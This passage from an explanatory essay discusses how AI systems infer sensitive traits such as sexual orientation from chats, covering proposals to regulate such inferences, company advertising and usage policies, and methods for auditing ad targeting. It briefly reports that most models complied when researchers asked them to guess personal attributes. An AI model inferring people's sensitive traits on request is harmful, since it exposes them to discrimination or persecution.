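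One objection is that a regulator or court would still have to make the hardest judgement, which is deciding what counts as "acceptable". The reliability test could also encourage more intrusion, because collecting more data is often the easiest way to improve a doubtful guess. Wachter and Mittelstadt can answer that accuracy is only one of the requirements, but a regulator may find it easier to check an accuracy percentage than to check whether an inference is acceptable.

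Language models also make the right hard to apply in practice. Each of Kosinski's regressions predicted one attribute chosen beforehand, but a chatbot makes many assumptions about a user while answering, and the probing experiments showed that some exist only in its internal state. No company could justify each one in advance. The right would work better if it applied when a service stores an inference, passes it on or uses it to make a decision.

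### Regulating the use instead

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that the law should focus on harm and risk, not on lists of sensitive data. If models can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, the lists either cover almost everything or miss much of what matters. A law could forbid landlords from excluding tenants because of their ethnicity, whether that information came from a form, a photograph or a chat. It could also apply when the landlord guesses wrong, just as the Americans with Disabilities Act already protects people whom an employer wrongly regards as disabled.

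Regulating use also allows inferences that protect people, some of which a blanket ban on inferring ethnicity would prohibit. After the disclosures about housing ads, Meta agreed in a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department to reduce racial differences in who saw them. To measure those differences without asking users their race, its system estimated race from surnames and neighbourhoods and reported the results only in aggregate.

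People often cannot detect a harmful use of inferred data, such as an advertiser withholding a housing advertisement from them. A stored label may also cause harm beyond its original use if it leaks, passes to a new owner or reaches a hostile government. A rule about advertising would not protect a man whose government learns that he has been labeled gay in a country where homosexuality is a crime. Because exposure can't be undone, there is a good case for restricting the creation and storage of the most dangerous labels as well as their use. An assumption that an AI model uses only for its next answer, without recording it, usually needs less regulation.

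### What the companies promise

Company rules treat profiling by customers separately from the company's own advertising, and strictness about one does not imply strictness about the other.

| Company | Limits on customers | Its own advertising |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its October 2025 policies ban classifying people by personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes | ChatGPT can choose ads from the current chat and, with personalization on, from past chats and memory |
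| Meta | Its Llama licences ban inferring private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so | Since December 2025 it has used chats with Meta AI to choose ads in many countries, but it says it excludes topics such as religion, health and sexual orientation |
| Google | Its generative AI policy bans using personal data without legally required consent and tracking people without consent | It says it does not personalize ads by race, religion, sexual orientation or health |
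| Anthropic | Its usage policy bans collecting or misusing private information without permission | It said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of ads |

OpenAI's rule for customers addresses inference most directly, and it would prohibit another business from using OpenAI's models to label the man. Meta's rule is nearly as explicit, but Meta would seldom learn if someone running Llama privately broke it. Published rules are also a poor guide to what the models will do, since most models complied when researchers asked them to guess personal attributes.

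To keep its advertising promise, Meta has to detect the excluded topics, as OpenAI does to enforce its rule against ads in sensitive conversations. Meta can fairly easily recognize a conversation about coming out, but it might classify a request for hotels in Sitges, a Spanish resort popular with gay travelers, as travel. The man who made that request could then see gay cruise ads even though no one at Meta had chosen to target his orientation. Google's promise is also difficult for outsiders to test, because click patterns can serve as a proxy for a sensitive attribute.

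### What an outsider can check

Data that leaves an app or website is the easiest to audit. The technical evidence in the Xandr case came from tests that the security firm mnemonic ran in 2019 for the Norwegian Consumer Council. Tests like these, and those that Bekos and colleagues ran on chatbot trackers, can show what data another company received but not what it inferred.

Researchers can learn more about what companies store from users' own records. They could use the right of access to examine newer memory systems, as Dash and colleagues did with ChatGPT's saved notes. The Commission's proposal could make such studies harder, because they depend on people being able to request their data for research. It would let companies refuse access requests that they consider abusive because the person has some aim other than protecting their data.

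To test whether ads reflect sexual orientation inferred from chats, researchers could create accounts that differ only in their chats. They would use half to ask about Sitges and show tunes, and half to ask about a resort and music with no gay associations. If a gay cruise appeared in 5% of ad slots for one group and 10% for the other, the researchers would need about 430 slots per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need more in practice, because ads shown to the same account are not independent. They would also have to vary the topics, because an ad for a Sitges hotel may reflect the destination rather than the user's presumed orientation.

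Even a clear difference would not show whether the service had stored a label or had only learned which ads people with similar chats tend to click. Only someone with access to the company's internal systems could tell, such as a regulator or an independent reviewer the company must let in. In a case like Xandr's, the data travels between companies, so a third party such as mnemonic can record it. There is no such transfer to record when a service draws the inference and picks the ad on its own servers.
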